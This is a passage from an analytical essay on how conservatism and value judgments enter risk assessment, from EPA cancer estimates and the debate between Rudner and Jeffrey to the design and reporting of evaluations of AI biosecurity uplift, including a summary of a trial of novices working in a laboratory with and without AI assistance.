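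The last condition can fail without anyone noticing. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple mentioned the pesticide EDB, whose main alternatives were perhaps no safer and had been studied less. He conceded that many safety measures, perhaps most, cause no obvious shift of risk.

For biological attacks, the harm from missing a hazard is plainly very great, but it isn't obvious that Whipple's other conditions hold. Money spent on restricting AI models can't be spent on vaccines or disease surveillance, and a biologist whose requests one model refuses may turn to another with weaker safeguards. An inflated estimate for one model could therefore leave people less safe.

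Whipple argued that a small error in a risk estimate does little damage when regulators control a hazard by degrees, as they usually do with chemicals. A standard that is slightly too strict costs more but gives more protection, and one that is slightly too loose saves money but allows more harm, so the gains and losses largely offset each other. Whipple warned, however, that this argument might not apply to biotechnologies or climate change. It also doesn't fit a decision about publishing a model's weights, which is closer to a yes-or-no choice than a matter of degree.

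### Policy choices that officials cannot see

Upper bounds also move decisions from officials to assessors. When the EPA counted benign tumours as if they were malignant, officials received a higher number without necessarily knowing why. Nichols and Zeckhauser compared this to performing autopsies on everyone who died and blaming cancer whenever a tumour turned up. An official who would have chosen more or less protection had no chance to say so, and the public could not hold her responsible for a choice she hadn't made.

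Once officials realise that estimates run high, some start to discount them. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected these officials to rely more on whether industry could afford the controls and on short-term political pressure. Whipple thought regulation would become less predictable and more arbitrary.

Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, describes the same problem in economics. Since 1981, most US federal agencies have had to analyse the costs and benefits of their largest regulations, and they rely on risk assessments to estimate the benefits of health rules. If those assessments already contain choices about how protective to be, the analysis will overstate or understate a regulation's benefits.

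Belzer's title names two kinds of assessment. A risk assessment estimates how much harm to expect. A safety assessment, as toxicologists usually use the term, identifies a dose that is very unlikely to hurt anyone, for example by dividing a dose that was harmless to animals by 100. Toxicologists can make this calculation as cautious as they like, but it doesn't estimate how many people would fall ill at twice the safe dose. An economist who treats the result as a risk estimate will get the benefits of regulation wrong.

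AI testing has a rough equivalent. Evaluators might give a model a deliberately easy test, reasoning that a model that fails it is too weak to worry about. But if the model passes, nobody should read its score as an estimate of how much it raises the risk of an attack.

### The expected value and its limits

Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrated their alternative with a chemical that might cause 1 cancer per 100,000 people under one set of assumptions, or 1 per 10,000 under another. Scientists think there is a 90% chance that the lower figure is right and a 10% chance that the higher one is. Since 1 in 10,000 equals 10 in 100,000, the expected risk per 100,000 people is

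0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

The expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. The EPA's method would have given 10 in 100,000, five times as much. The most likely value is 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't account for the 10% chance that the risk is ten times higher.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to report each estimate with its probability, and officials to base most decisions on the mean. They thought a range alone was not enough. An official who receives only "between 1 and 10 in 100,000" has to decide for herself which end is more believable, and that is a scientific question.

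They admitted that this was a long-term goal. At some steps, such as extrapolating from animals to humans, nobody could calculate the probabilities objectively, so assessors would have to rely on experts' subjective judgments. Whipple was more doubtful. He thought there was sometimes no reasonable way to weight competing assumptions, and that asking experts raised the question of whose opinion to accept. His claim that means minimise the cost of errors is hard to apply in such cases, because calculating a mean requires weights.

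Defenders of upper bounds also appealed to *risk aversion*, the willingness to pay more than a gamble's expected loss to avoid it. A homeowner may pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although her expected loss is only $100. Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted that this was rational. But she buys the insurance because losing the house would hurt a great deal, not because she overestimates the chance of fire.

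They used their two chemicals to show why risk aversion is irrelevant to someone facing a cancer risk. Whether she takes the known risk of 1 in 10,000 or the 5% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk, she ends up either with cancer or without it. Insurance changes the homeowner's possible outcomes, but her choice of chemical changes only how likely she is to get cancer, so she should choose the one with the lower overall probability.

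The reply is harder to make when a whole population shares the risk. If 100,000 people use the first chemical, about 10 will get cancer each year. If they use the second, there is a 5% chance of about 100 cancers and a 95% chance of none. (Nichols and Zeckhauser gave these case numbers for a million people, but their rates would produce ten times as many.) The second chemical causes half as many cancers on average, but someone who especially dreads large disasters might prefer the first. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought this preference mattered little for environmental carcinogens, whose victims are few and scattered. The victims of a deliberate epidemic would be neither, so a policymaker may want to give such an epidemic extra weight when she sets A, the loss that safeguards would avert.

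### Were the official estimates too high?

Critics of upper bounds assumed that standard methods greatly overstated cancer risks. Finkel (1989) doubted this in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* His most direct evidence was a study by Allen, Crump and Shipp, which compared predictions from animal tests with cancers in people for about 23 substances with usable data on both. The predictions were fairly accurate on average, but some were far too high and others far too low.

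Critics of the EPA could object that substances with good human data are not a fair sample. Finkel acknowledged that the study left out chemicals that cause cancer in rodents but lack evidence of causing it in humans, and assessors might overstate the risks of those chemicals most. But the human data mostly came from small groups of relatively healthy workers, so they could understate the risk to everyone else. In any case, agreement on average answers only one of the criticisms, because large errors in both directions would still put risks in the wrong order.

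Finkel also questioned whether the supposedly cautious assumptions were cautious. The EPA usually had data only on male and female rats and mice, and even the most sensitive of these four groups could be less sensitive than humans. Straight-line extrapolation to low doses had a reputation as the most cautious plausible method, but for vinyl chloride, extrapolating from high doses gave a potency nine times lower than low-dose tests did. Assessors also often ignored indirect exposures, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and they treated all humans as equally susceptible.

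Cautious assumptions in one place may therefore make up for omissions in another, and removing only the caution can make an estimate less accurate. This could happen if assessors removed the safety margins from an AI evaluation that tested the model without useful tools. But that possibility is a poor reason to keep the margins in the estimate, since nobody has shown that the two errors are the same size. An assessor who knows about an omission can correct for it openly instead.

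In 1987 the EPA proposed cutting its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of about 9. It based the new figure on a model, built by industry researchers, of how mice and humans process the chemical, and used a best estimate for each of the model's 46 biological quantities. Two government scientists later repeated the calculation 1,000 times, drawing each quantity at random from its plausible range. The 95th percentile of their results was higher than the EPA's original figure. Finkel concluded that if the agency had wanted to keep reporting a 95th percentile, it might have raised its estimate by a factor of 1.5.

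Much of the change between the two official figures for the solvent may have come from replacing a cautious estimate with a central one, but someone who saw only the figures would think scientists had found the solvent to be much safer. Evaluators could mislead people in the same way if they reported the upper end of the plausible range for one AI model and the middle of the range for the next.

### Values in the choice of statistic

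Finkel's deeper objection was that no summary of an uncertain quantity is neutral. He considered a lognormal distribution with a median of 10, where the true value very probably lies within a factor of 25 of the median in either direction. Its most likely value is about 0.75, its mean about 36.5 and its 95th percentile about 141. In his view, choosing among these numbers means deciding which errors are worse. The median treats underestimates and overestimates as equally bad, while the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad, because the true value has a 5% chance of being higher and a 95% chance of being lower.

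A policymaker needs the mean to compare the expected loss with the cost of safeguards. This is a better argument for the mean than Finkel's, which was that it is sensible for people who care about the size of an error as well as its direction. Finkel's argument isn't quite right, because the median can suit those people too. The median minimises the average harm if the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, while the mean does so if the harm grows with the square of the error.

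In the earlier example, a missed attack was 499 times as bad as needless safeguards. By Finkel's logic, the assessor should then report the 99.8th percentile, but the policymaker's threshold of 0.2% already accounts for that difference. Finkel's reasoning works when the assessor's number alone determines the decision, but not when a policymaker compares that number with her own threshold.

### The case for plausible conservatism

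Finkel later sat on the committee that wrote the National Research Council's 1994 report. An appendix by one of its members, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argued that when scientists consider several assumptions plausible, the EPA should use the one that gives the highest risk estimate. The agency would then measure the remaining uncertainty, and officials would openly choose how cautious to be about it. The agency would give up a default only if scientists generally agreed that the alternative was now the most cautious of the plausible options.

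According to the appendix, the public would rather spend too much on safety than lose lives by spending too little. It gave the example of a traveller who doesn't know whether she'll find a 20-minute queue at the airport or none. She won't plan around a best guess somewhere in between, because missing the flight is much worse than waiting at the gate.

The traveller is right to leave early, but that doesn't mean her taxi driver should tell her that a 40-minute journey takes an hour. If she believes him and adds 20 minutes of her own, she will wait longer than she would have chosen to. She can set a sensible margin only if she knows how long the journey usually takes and how much it varies.

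The appendix's stronger objection is that officials cannot simply multiply a central estimate by a standard safety factor. Suppose two risks have the same median, 1, but the mean is 2.7 for the first and 14 for the second, which is more uncertain. An official who multiplies each median by 3 gets a figure slightly above the first risk's expected value but only about a fifth of the second's, so she has no safety margin for the second risk. She can't know this unless the assessor has examined the high end of the range and reported it.

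This is also why the appendix treats cautious estimates as a necessary step towards accurate ones. The mean depends so heavily on very high values that an assessor can't calculate it without first working out how bad things might plausibly be. The argument supports studying the high end but not reporting it alone.

The appendix also showed that multiplying cautious estimates can understate risk. If each factor is uncertain enough, its 95th percentile can be lower than its mean, and multiplying several 95th percentiles then gives less than the expected risk. Doubling five expected values, as in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, still overstates the risk by a factor of 32. Multiplying percentiles can overstate or understate the risk, depending on how skewed the factors are.

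The committee could not agree on plausible conservatism, and its report recommended neither that principle nor the one in a rival appendix, which argued that assessors should make full use of the scientific evidence and leave caution to officials. But the case for plausible conservatism agrees with Nichols and Zeckhauser that differing amounts of caution can lead officials to rank risks wrongly. It suggests making additional central estimates for ranking, while noting that these don't guarantee a correct order either, since one risk can have the higher mean and another the higher upper bound.

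### Averaging theories that contradict each other

Nichols and Zeckhauser's figure of 2 in 100,000 averages the results of two sets of assumptions, and perhaps neither set gives that answer. Finkel thought this was a serious flaw when the assumptions come from rival theories. He wrote that most people can tell half a loaf of bread from a coin flip for a whole one. Similarly, if a chemical is harmless below some dose under one theory but not under another, the average is an intermediate risk that is wrong whichever theory is true.

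He also objected that the average depends on how much weight someone gives each theory, so the assessor's opinion can again pass for a scientific result. Averaging also rewards companies for promoting doubtful theories, since even a small weight on "no risk" lowers the official number. As an example, Finkel pointed to a 1987 draft in which the EPA proposed lowering its estimate for dioxin by a factor of 17, partly because the new figure was near the midpoint of the range between two theories. In 1988 the agency kept the figure but justified it differently.

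The Research Council's 1994 committee disagreed about what to tell officials when a risk is either zero or unacceptably high, but it agreed that an analysis should not report only the average of the two. This is largely compatible with Nichols and Zeckhauser's position, because they too wanted assessors to report the separate estimates and their probabilities. The remaining disagreement is over whether officials should act on the average.

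For a single decision that can't be postponed, an assessor should usually report the mean, because the expected loss depends only on the mean. But in the earlier example of the company that could wait for a study before publishing its model's weights, the mean didn't show that the study might change the decision. If research might soon decide between competing theories, an assessor should report the estimate under each theory separately. For example, some experts might think that novices mainly lack hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply, while others think they mainly lack knowledge, which it can.

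### A proposed rule about central estimates

In 2006 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' major regulations, proposed standards for federal risk assessments. Assessments used to analyse regulations would have to give, whenever possible, a range of plausible estimates "including central or expected estimates". Assessments likely to affect important policies or business decisions would have to highlight central estimates along with high and low ones.

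OMB said a central estimate could be the mean, a weighted combination of estimates from different assumptions, or whichever estimate seemed most representative. It also treated "central" and "expected" as synonyms. Evaluators with the earlier table of extra successes among novices might therefore have reported the most likely value of 0, the median of 1 or the mean of 6, and called any of them representative.

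The National Research Council's *Standards for Risk Assessment* (2007), a chapter in its review of the bulletin, agreed that a single estimate can mislead and that assessors should present ranges. But the reviewers objected that "expected value" is a technical term for the mean, whereas there are many kinds of central estimate. They wanted assessors to replace "central", "expected" and "plausible" with precise terms. They also repeated the 1994 committee's warning against averaging fundamentally different predictions without considering how each would affect the decision.

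The reviewers' other objection concerned *variability*, the real differences between people. More research can reduce uncertainty about a fact, but not variability. Public health agencies often try to protect children, the elderly or the sick, and a standard that suits the average person may not protect them. The reviewers noted that assessors could still use a mean if they calculated it for the vulnerable group. The objection is therefore mainly a reason for assessors to state which group a mean describes.

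In AI biosecurity, the people who use the model vary as well. A trial might find that a model gives the average volunteer almost no help, while a few with some training benefit a great deal. If would-be attackers are more like those few, the average understates the risk. Evaluators would then need an estimate for the people most likely to misuse the model, because using the 95th percentile of their uncertainty about the average wouldn't reliably correct the error.

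The reviewers also thought that some decisions don't need a central estimate. NASA's engineers wanted a single limit for each chemical in a spacecraft's air to use as a design target, so the agency published protective limits without ranges but explained how it had derived each one. This makes sense when one organisation sets both the limit and its purpose, but it would be less suitable for a figure that other people will use in a different calculation.

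The Research Council recommended that OMB withdraw the bulletin, and OMB never finalized it. In September 2007, OMB and the White House science office instead sent agencies a memorandum on general principles of risk analysis, which built on a set from 1995.

### Central estimates of rare catastrophes

The choice of statistic matters most when a small chance of a very high value dominates the average. Finkel gave the example of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average concentration was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five had more than that, because a few homes with very high levels pulled up the average.

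Estimates of catastrophic risk can be far more skewed. Suppose an assessor gives the annual probability of an AI-assisted attack a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.02%, in which one standard deviation is a factor of 10. That means about a two in three chance that the true probability is between 0.002% and 0.2%. As before, safeguards cost $20 million a year and would avert a $10 billion loss.

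| Statistic | Annual probability of an attack | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 0.0001% | $10,000 |
| Median | 0.02% | $2 million |
| Mean | 0.28% | $28 million |
| 90th percentile | 0.38% | $38 million |
| 95th percentile | 0.88% | $88 million |

The mean is 14 times the median, and the safeguards are worth buying if the policymaker relies on the mean but not if she relies on the median. There is only about a one in eight chance that the true probability is higher than the mean, so a critic might easily mistake the mean for a cautious estimate and ask the assessor for a more central one. If the assessor then reported the median, the policymaker would reject safeguards that are worth buying.

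The mean has its own weakness, because about half of it comes from the top 1% of the distribution. If the assessor removed those values as impossible, the mean would fall to about 0.15% and the safeguards would no longer be worth their cost. Data on ordinary years can hardly settle whether she should remove them, so two careful assessors could agree about nearly everything and still report means on opposite sides of the threshold. A policymaker given a mean therefore needs to know how much of it depends on the extreme values.

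With still more uncertainty, even the 95th percentile can be lower than the mean. In a lognormal distribution, this happens once the 95th percentile is more than about 224 times the median. An assessor who reported that percentile as a cautious figure would understate the expected loss, and a policymaker who reduced it to remove the supposed caution would make the error worse. If a rule required only a "central estimate", an assessor could report any of the first three numbers in the table, so the rule must specify which one to report.

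## Whether an assessor can leave value judgments out

Assessors who are told to report the mean know how to summarise their uncertainty, but they have to make many other choices first. The Red Book conceded that some of those choices are matters of policy. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about whether scientists can make such choices without judging how bad a mistake would be.

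An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Evaluators give each new AI model 100 questions on planning and troubleshooting harmless laboratory work. If a model scores low enough, they report that they have "ruled out" its ability to help a novice do something dangerous. Some AI developers set real cutoffs of this kind. The evaluators gave the same test to many earlier models and know from trials which of them had the ability. Models with the ability averaged 70 and the others averaged 50, and the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. About one new model in ten has the ability. The evaluators must decide how low a score must be to rule out the ability.

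### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work, and not only as citizens who choose what to study. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question that science alone can't answer.

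Rudner's examples came from quality control. A manufacturer should want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

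The invented test supports him. The evaluators can calculate the chance that a model with a given score has the ability. The best cut-off is the score at which the expected harm from wrongly ruling out the ability equals the expected harm from a false alarm, so the cut-off depends on how bad the evaluators think each mistake is.

| Missed danger compared with a false alarm | Best cut-off | Dangerous models wrongly ruled out | Harmless models not ruled out |
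|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 71 | 54% | 2% |
| 19 times as bad | 56 | 8% | 27% |
| 499 times as bad | 40 | 0.1% | 84% |

The evidence is the same in every row. An evaluator who chooses 50 because it is a round number has also weighed the two mistakes without noticing, since 50 is the best cut-off only if a missed danger is about 66 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Reporting a probability instead

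Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine being tested for live virus, which a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single decision to accept or reject the batch would be wrong for one of them. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give both of them the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide.

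In the invented test, a score of 50 means a probability of about 1.5% that the model has the ability. An executive considering a public release may think a missed danger is 499 times as bad as a false alarm. She would then need a probability below 0.2%, so she can't treat the ability as ruled out. A colleague who wants to offer the same model only to vetted hospital researchers may think a missed danger is 19 times as bad. He would need a probability below 5%, so he can treat the ability as ruled out. If the evaluators had reported only whether the ability was ruled out, they would have misled either the executive or her colleague.

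Rudner had answered this proposal three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who states that the probability is 1.5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 1.5%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. The figure depends on assumptions that the evaluators might have wrong. If three in ten new models have the ability, instead of one in ten, a score of 50 means a probability of 5.5%, and the colleague should change his mind.

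Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities, just as they should not accept any others. He still considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He insisted only that they could not save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

An evaluator can meet part of the objection with arithmetic. If she thinks one in ten and three in ten are equally likely, she can avoid choosing between them by averaging them to two in ten, which gives a probability of 3.3%. But someone still has to decide whether that estimate is good enough to publish or whether she should spend another month studying earlier models, and that decision depends on what is at stake.

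Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion, partly because of the form in which advisers have to communicate. For example, if a company's reporting template offers only "ruled out", "possible" and "likely", an evaluator who estimates a probability of 1.5% has to choose one of the three, and that choice involves the kind of value judgment that Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

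### Choices inside the study

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, thought Jeffrey's division of labour failed for a more practical reason. Scientists make choices that risk error throughout a study. The people who use the result never hear about most of these choices, so officials can't weigh their consequences.

Her main example was a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed dioxin to rats for two years. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, in 1980 for the EPA, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven experts disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. The new count led Maine to relax its regulation.

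A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may leave the public exposed. Calling them all malignant will raise some false alarms, which may cost industry money needlessly. Douglas argued that pathologists who can foresee these effects should consider them. She thought values matter only in deciding which mistakes to risk when the evidence leaves room for error. They cannot replace evidence, because wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it.

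One remedy Douglas considered was to hide each rat's dose from the pathologists. If the pathologists lean the same way on every slide, the difference between dosed and undosed rats stays about the same. The remedy didn't fully work, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver and most of the borderline growths were in the rats given those doses.

Graders face the same problem in the invented test. Suppose a model gives half-right answers to 12 questions. Strict graders would give the model a score of 44 and generous ones 56, which would put the probability that it has the ability at 0.45% or 4.8%, respectively. If graders treated earlier models the same way, the effect of their strictness or generosity largely cancels out. But newer models may write more of these plausible, half-right answers than older ones did, just as the dosed rats had more of the doubtful growths. The executive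 sees only one score and doesn't know that the graders' strictness or generosity could have changed the probability about tenfold.

Scientists also have to choose a model of how the harm arises. In the dioxin study, rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. Some scientists took this as a sign that small doses are safe. Others pointed out that with 50 rats in each group, the study couldn't have detected a 1% increase. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin as those that didn't. An evaluator who says a low score "rules out" an ability is similarly assuming that an AI model gives no real help until it reaches a certain level. If every extra point brings a little more help, a low score means only that the help is small.

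Douglas's doctoral dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concludes that nobody can claim risk assessment is free of values. Her examples show that scientists make consequential choices where evidence is lacking, but not that they must make those choices in private.

### Saying less, and saying it safely

The philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free advice in 2013 on roughly these grounds. He argued that Rudner and Douglas assumed scientists must give policymakers plain answers, such as "dioxin has a safe threshold", when scientists can give hedged ones. *To hedge or not to hedge* sorts his hedges into those that weaken a claim by adding a qualification or condition and those that present several interpretations of the data. Scientists who disagree about whether dioxin has a safe threshold can report what follows if it does and what follows if it doesn't.

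Betz took as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge and recommends a kind of statement for each. Authors who know a lot can give a probability distribution, while authors who know very little should say so. Betz thought a scientist could keep weakening a claim until it was as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic. The claim could still be wrong, but no policymaker needs to worry about that kind of doubt.

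Douglas argued in 2009 that a scientist who reports her uncertainty still makes a value judgment, because she must decide that she has described the uncertainty accurately enough. Betz agreed about some hedged claims but not all, since a claim can be so weak that no serious doubt about it remains.

In the invented test, the evaluators could report both the strict and the generous scores, and calculate the probability under each assumption about how common the ability is. Their range would then be 0.45% to 16%. The executive planning a public release needs a probability below 0.2%. The whole range is above that, so she doesn't need a more precise answer, and Betz is right about her case. Her colleague needs a probability below 5%, which falls inside the range, so he can't decide from the range alone. He will probably ask the evaluators which end they believe.

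Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. A scientist who hedges, for example, makes fewer mistakes but is less useful. The evaluators must also decide which assumptions to include. According to *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023), a party with money and connections can nearly always find a qualified expert to defend the interpretation it prefers. If a company's expert argued that only one new model in a hundred has the ability, the bottom of the range would fall to 0.04%, and the public release would no longer be an easy case. To exclude that figure, the evaluators would have to judge that it isn't credible.

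A hedge without numbers or conditions, such as "We cannot rule out that the model helps novices", easily meets Betz's standard because it is nearly always true. But an executive has to guess how much caution it contains, as with the testers' "may". Conditional hedges, such as "if one new model in ten has the ability, the probability is 1.5%", are more useful for avoiding double counting.

### When estimates differ a millionfold

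In *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), Howard Latin, a law professor at Rutgers, reached a conclusion similar to Douglas's. The EPA's cancer guidelines told assessors to use the most scientifically appropriate interpretation and to disregard the consequences of regulation. Latin thought the science was too weak for assessors to do this. Estimates of the risk from saccharin had differed by a factor of more than a million, and those for TCE, a contaminant of drinking water, by a factor of many millions. When estimates differ that much, choosing one can decide whether a risk looks acceptable, whatever values the risk manager holds. Latin concluded that social policy should influence the choice of estimate as much as it influences the decision about which risks to accept.

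Latin also thought that scientists and regulators should respond to uncertainty differently. A scientist can suspend judgment until better data arrive, but a regulator who does so has in effect decided for whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. Similarly, when a test of an AI model is inconclusive, the outcome depends on a rule the company chose before the test. The model is released if the rule is to release unless evaluators find a danger, and withheld if the rule is to wait until they have ruled one out.

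He makes a strong case that the EPA's estimates already included policy choices. Assessors used cautious assumptions on some important questions and best guesses on others, and the agencies had never explained why. Officials might not have known that the estimates mixed the two.

Assessors may still be able to separate value judgments from risk estimates. Latin wanted agencies to apply their policy judgments coherently and to explain and defend them in public, which requires being able to identify them. Some of the considerations he wanted assessors to use also belong outside the assessment. For example, the manager's threshold should already reflect the potential for catastrophe if an estimate proved wrong. His argument is stronger for rules about gaps in the evidence, such as which model to use at low doses, than for the size of the harm.

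### Closer contact between assessors and managers

The National Research Council came to accept much of this criticism. The Red Book had made risk characterization the last of its four steps. *Understanding Risk* (1996), written by a later National Academies committee, called this step a matter of "complex, value-laden judgments" and recommended that technical experts discuss those judgments with the people the decision would affect, including people who lacked technical training but knew things the experts didn't.

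The 1996 National Academies committee proposed an *analytic-deliberative process*, in which analysis and discussion are equally important for understanding a risk. It traced judgments through the whole process, from formulating the problem and choosing the options and outcomes to consider, to gathering and combining information. The decision at hand was supposed to guide every step. For the invented test, this would mean asking executives, biologists and public health officials beforehand what they intended to do with the score. They might point out that a single cut-off can't serve both a public release and a hospital programme, or that nobody had planned to count the research that strict filters would delay.

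In *Science and Decisions* (2009), another Council committee wanted assessors to start from the options for reducing a risk and plan each assessment to compare them, which requires involving managers from the beginning. The committee still explicitly kept the Red Book's conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, and warned that managers' preferences should not improperly influence the results.

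### Attackers who respond to defences

Biological attacks make it harder to separate estimating risk from setting safety margins, because attackers, unlike chemicals, can change their plans. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) severely criticised it for mathematical and statistical mistakes, and for models far more detailed than the data could support. The report also questioned the department's modelling of terrorists, which did not treat them as intelligent adversaries. DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that it considered credible, substantiated and actionable.

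Suppose that without safeguards on an AI model, the probability of an attack is 0.3% a year and an attack would cause $20 billion in damage. The expected loss is $60 million a year. Safeguards that stop half of the attacks save $30 million a year and cost $20 million a year, so they are worth buying. But if half of the attackers they stop succeed with a different AI model instead, the safeguards save only $15 million a year, which is less than they cost. An assessor who assumed that attackers would not switch models would get the decision wrong.

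Nobody can estimate the risk of an attack without assuming some set of defences. An executive who receives a figure of 0.15% might conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary, when the figure is low because the assessor assumed they were in place. Assessors can avoid this by estimating the risk separately under each option for safeguards. Managers choose the options, but estimating what attackers would do under each one is still part of risk assessment.

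An assessor who doesn't know how attackers would respond may want to assume the worst. Jeffrey discussed such a decision rule, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which treats nature as an opponent who makes whatever choice hurts us most. Jeffrey objected that nature doesn't care what people like or dislike. The assumption is less strange for attackers, who do care, although real ones also make mistakes and lack skills.

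Yet assuming the worst about attackers may not be cautious. If every attacker whom the safeguards stop finds an equally good substitute, the estimated risk with safeguards is as high as it can be, but the safeguards do not reduce it. The assumption that raises the risk estimate is then also a reason not to spend money on safeguards. An assessor who calls an assumption about attackers "conservative" therefore needs to say which decision it is conservative for.

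### Writing the caution down

Brown, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, reports that most specialists reject the ideal of value-free science. Several of those who want to preserve part of it no longer ask scientists to exclude values completely. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, wants scientists to minimise the influence of values when accepting or rejecting claims. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and set out different policies for different goals.

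Even Rudner, who thought value judgments unavoidable, wanted scientists to be precise about which ones they had made. This precision is enough to prevent most double counting. The evaluators in the invented test could write that the model scored 50, that this implies a 1.5% probability that it has the ability, assuming one new model in ten does, and that they use a cut-off of 40 because company policy treats a missed danger as 499 times as bad as a false alarm. An executive who thinks the ratio should be 19 can recalculate. One who agrees with 499 can see that the cut-off already reflects it. If she had known only the cut-off, she might have made it ten times stricter to account for the harm of a missed danger. That would have lowered it to about 28, and the test would have flagged more than 98% of harmless models.

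Evaluators can sometimes measure a leaning they haven't noticed and so can't declare. Two groups of graders could mark the same answers, one strictly and the other generously. If the scores were 44 and 56, the evaluators would know that the treatment of borderline answers could move the result by 12 points, and they could report both scores.

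## Caution inside evaluators' tests and estimates of biological uplift

Evaluators' caution can affect a result through choices other than how strictly they grade. Before grading, they choose whom to test, which version of the model to give participants and what to compare them with. Afterwards, they choose how to word their report. All of these choices can raise or lower the estimate of uplift. The largest public laboratory trial of biological uplift is a good example because the researchers described most of their choices.

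### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

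Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They were told what to achieve but not how. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

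Other results looked better for AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed all but one of them. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to use.

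Because so few people finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the results. It suggested that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence as a whole, the ratio was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

### Correction, margin or neither

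The same choice can be a bias correction in one evaluation and a safety margin in another, depending on the question the evaluators want to answer.

| Choice | Usual effect on the estimate | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Up or down | Neither, if stated; a margin if a worst case stands in for a typical one |
| Switching safeguards off | Up | Neither, when asking what the model can do; a margin, when asking about a product with working safeguards |
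| Stronger elicitation | Up | A bias correction up to the skill that attackers would have; a margin beyond it |
| Weaker comparison group | Up | Neither, if stated, because it changes the meaning of "uplift" |
| Written test instead of laboratory work | Usually up | An uncorrected bias; a margin if evaluators keep it because it errs high |
| Final wording | Up or down | A margin if it reports the top of the range |

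For their threat scenario, Hong and colleagues gave novices a stocked laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find the materials and set up the space, so this probably raised success rates in both groups. But participants couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, which probably lowered them. These choices define what the trial measured. They add hidden caution only if someone reports the result without them, for example by quoting 5.2% as the chance that a novice with AI could complete an entire real project. Hong and colleagues warn against that kind of conclusion.

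The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. This is the right test for a company that wants to know what its model could do if someone evaded the filters. But the result overestimates how much help ordinary users will get from the finished product, by however much the filters reduce that help.

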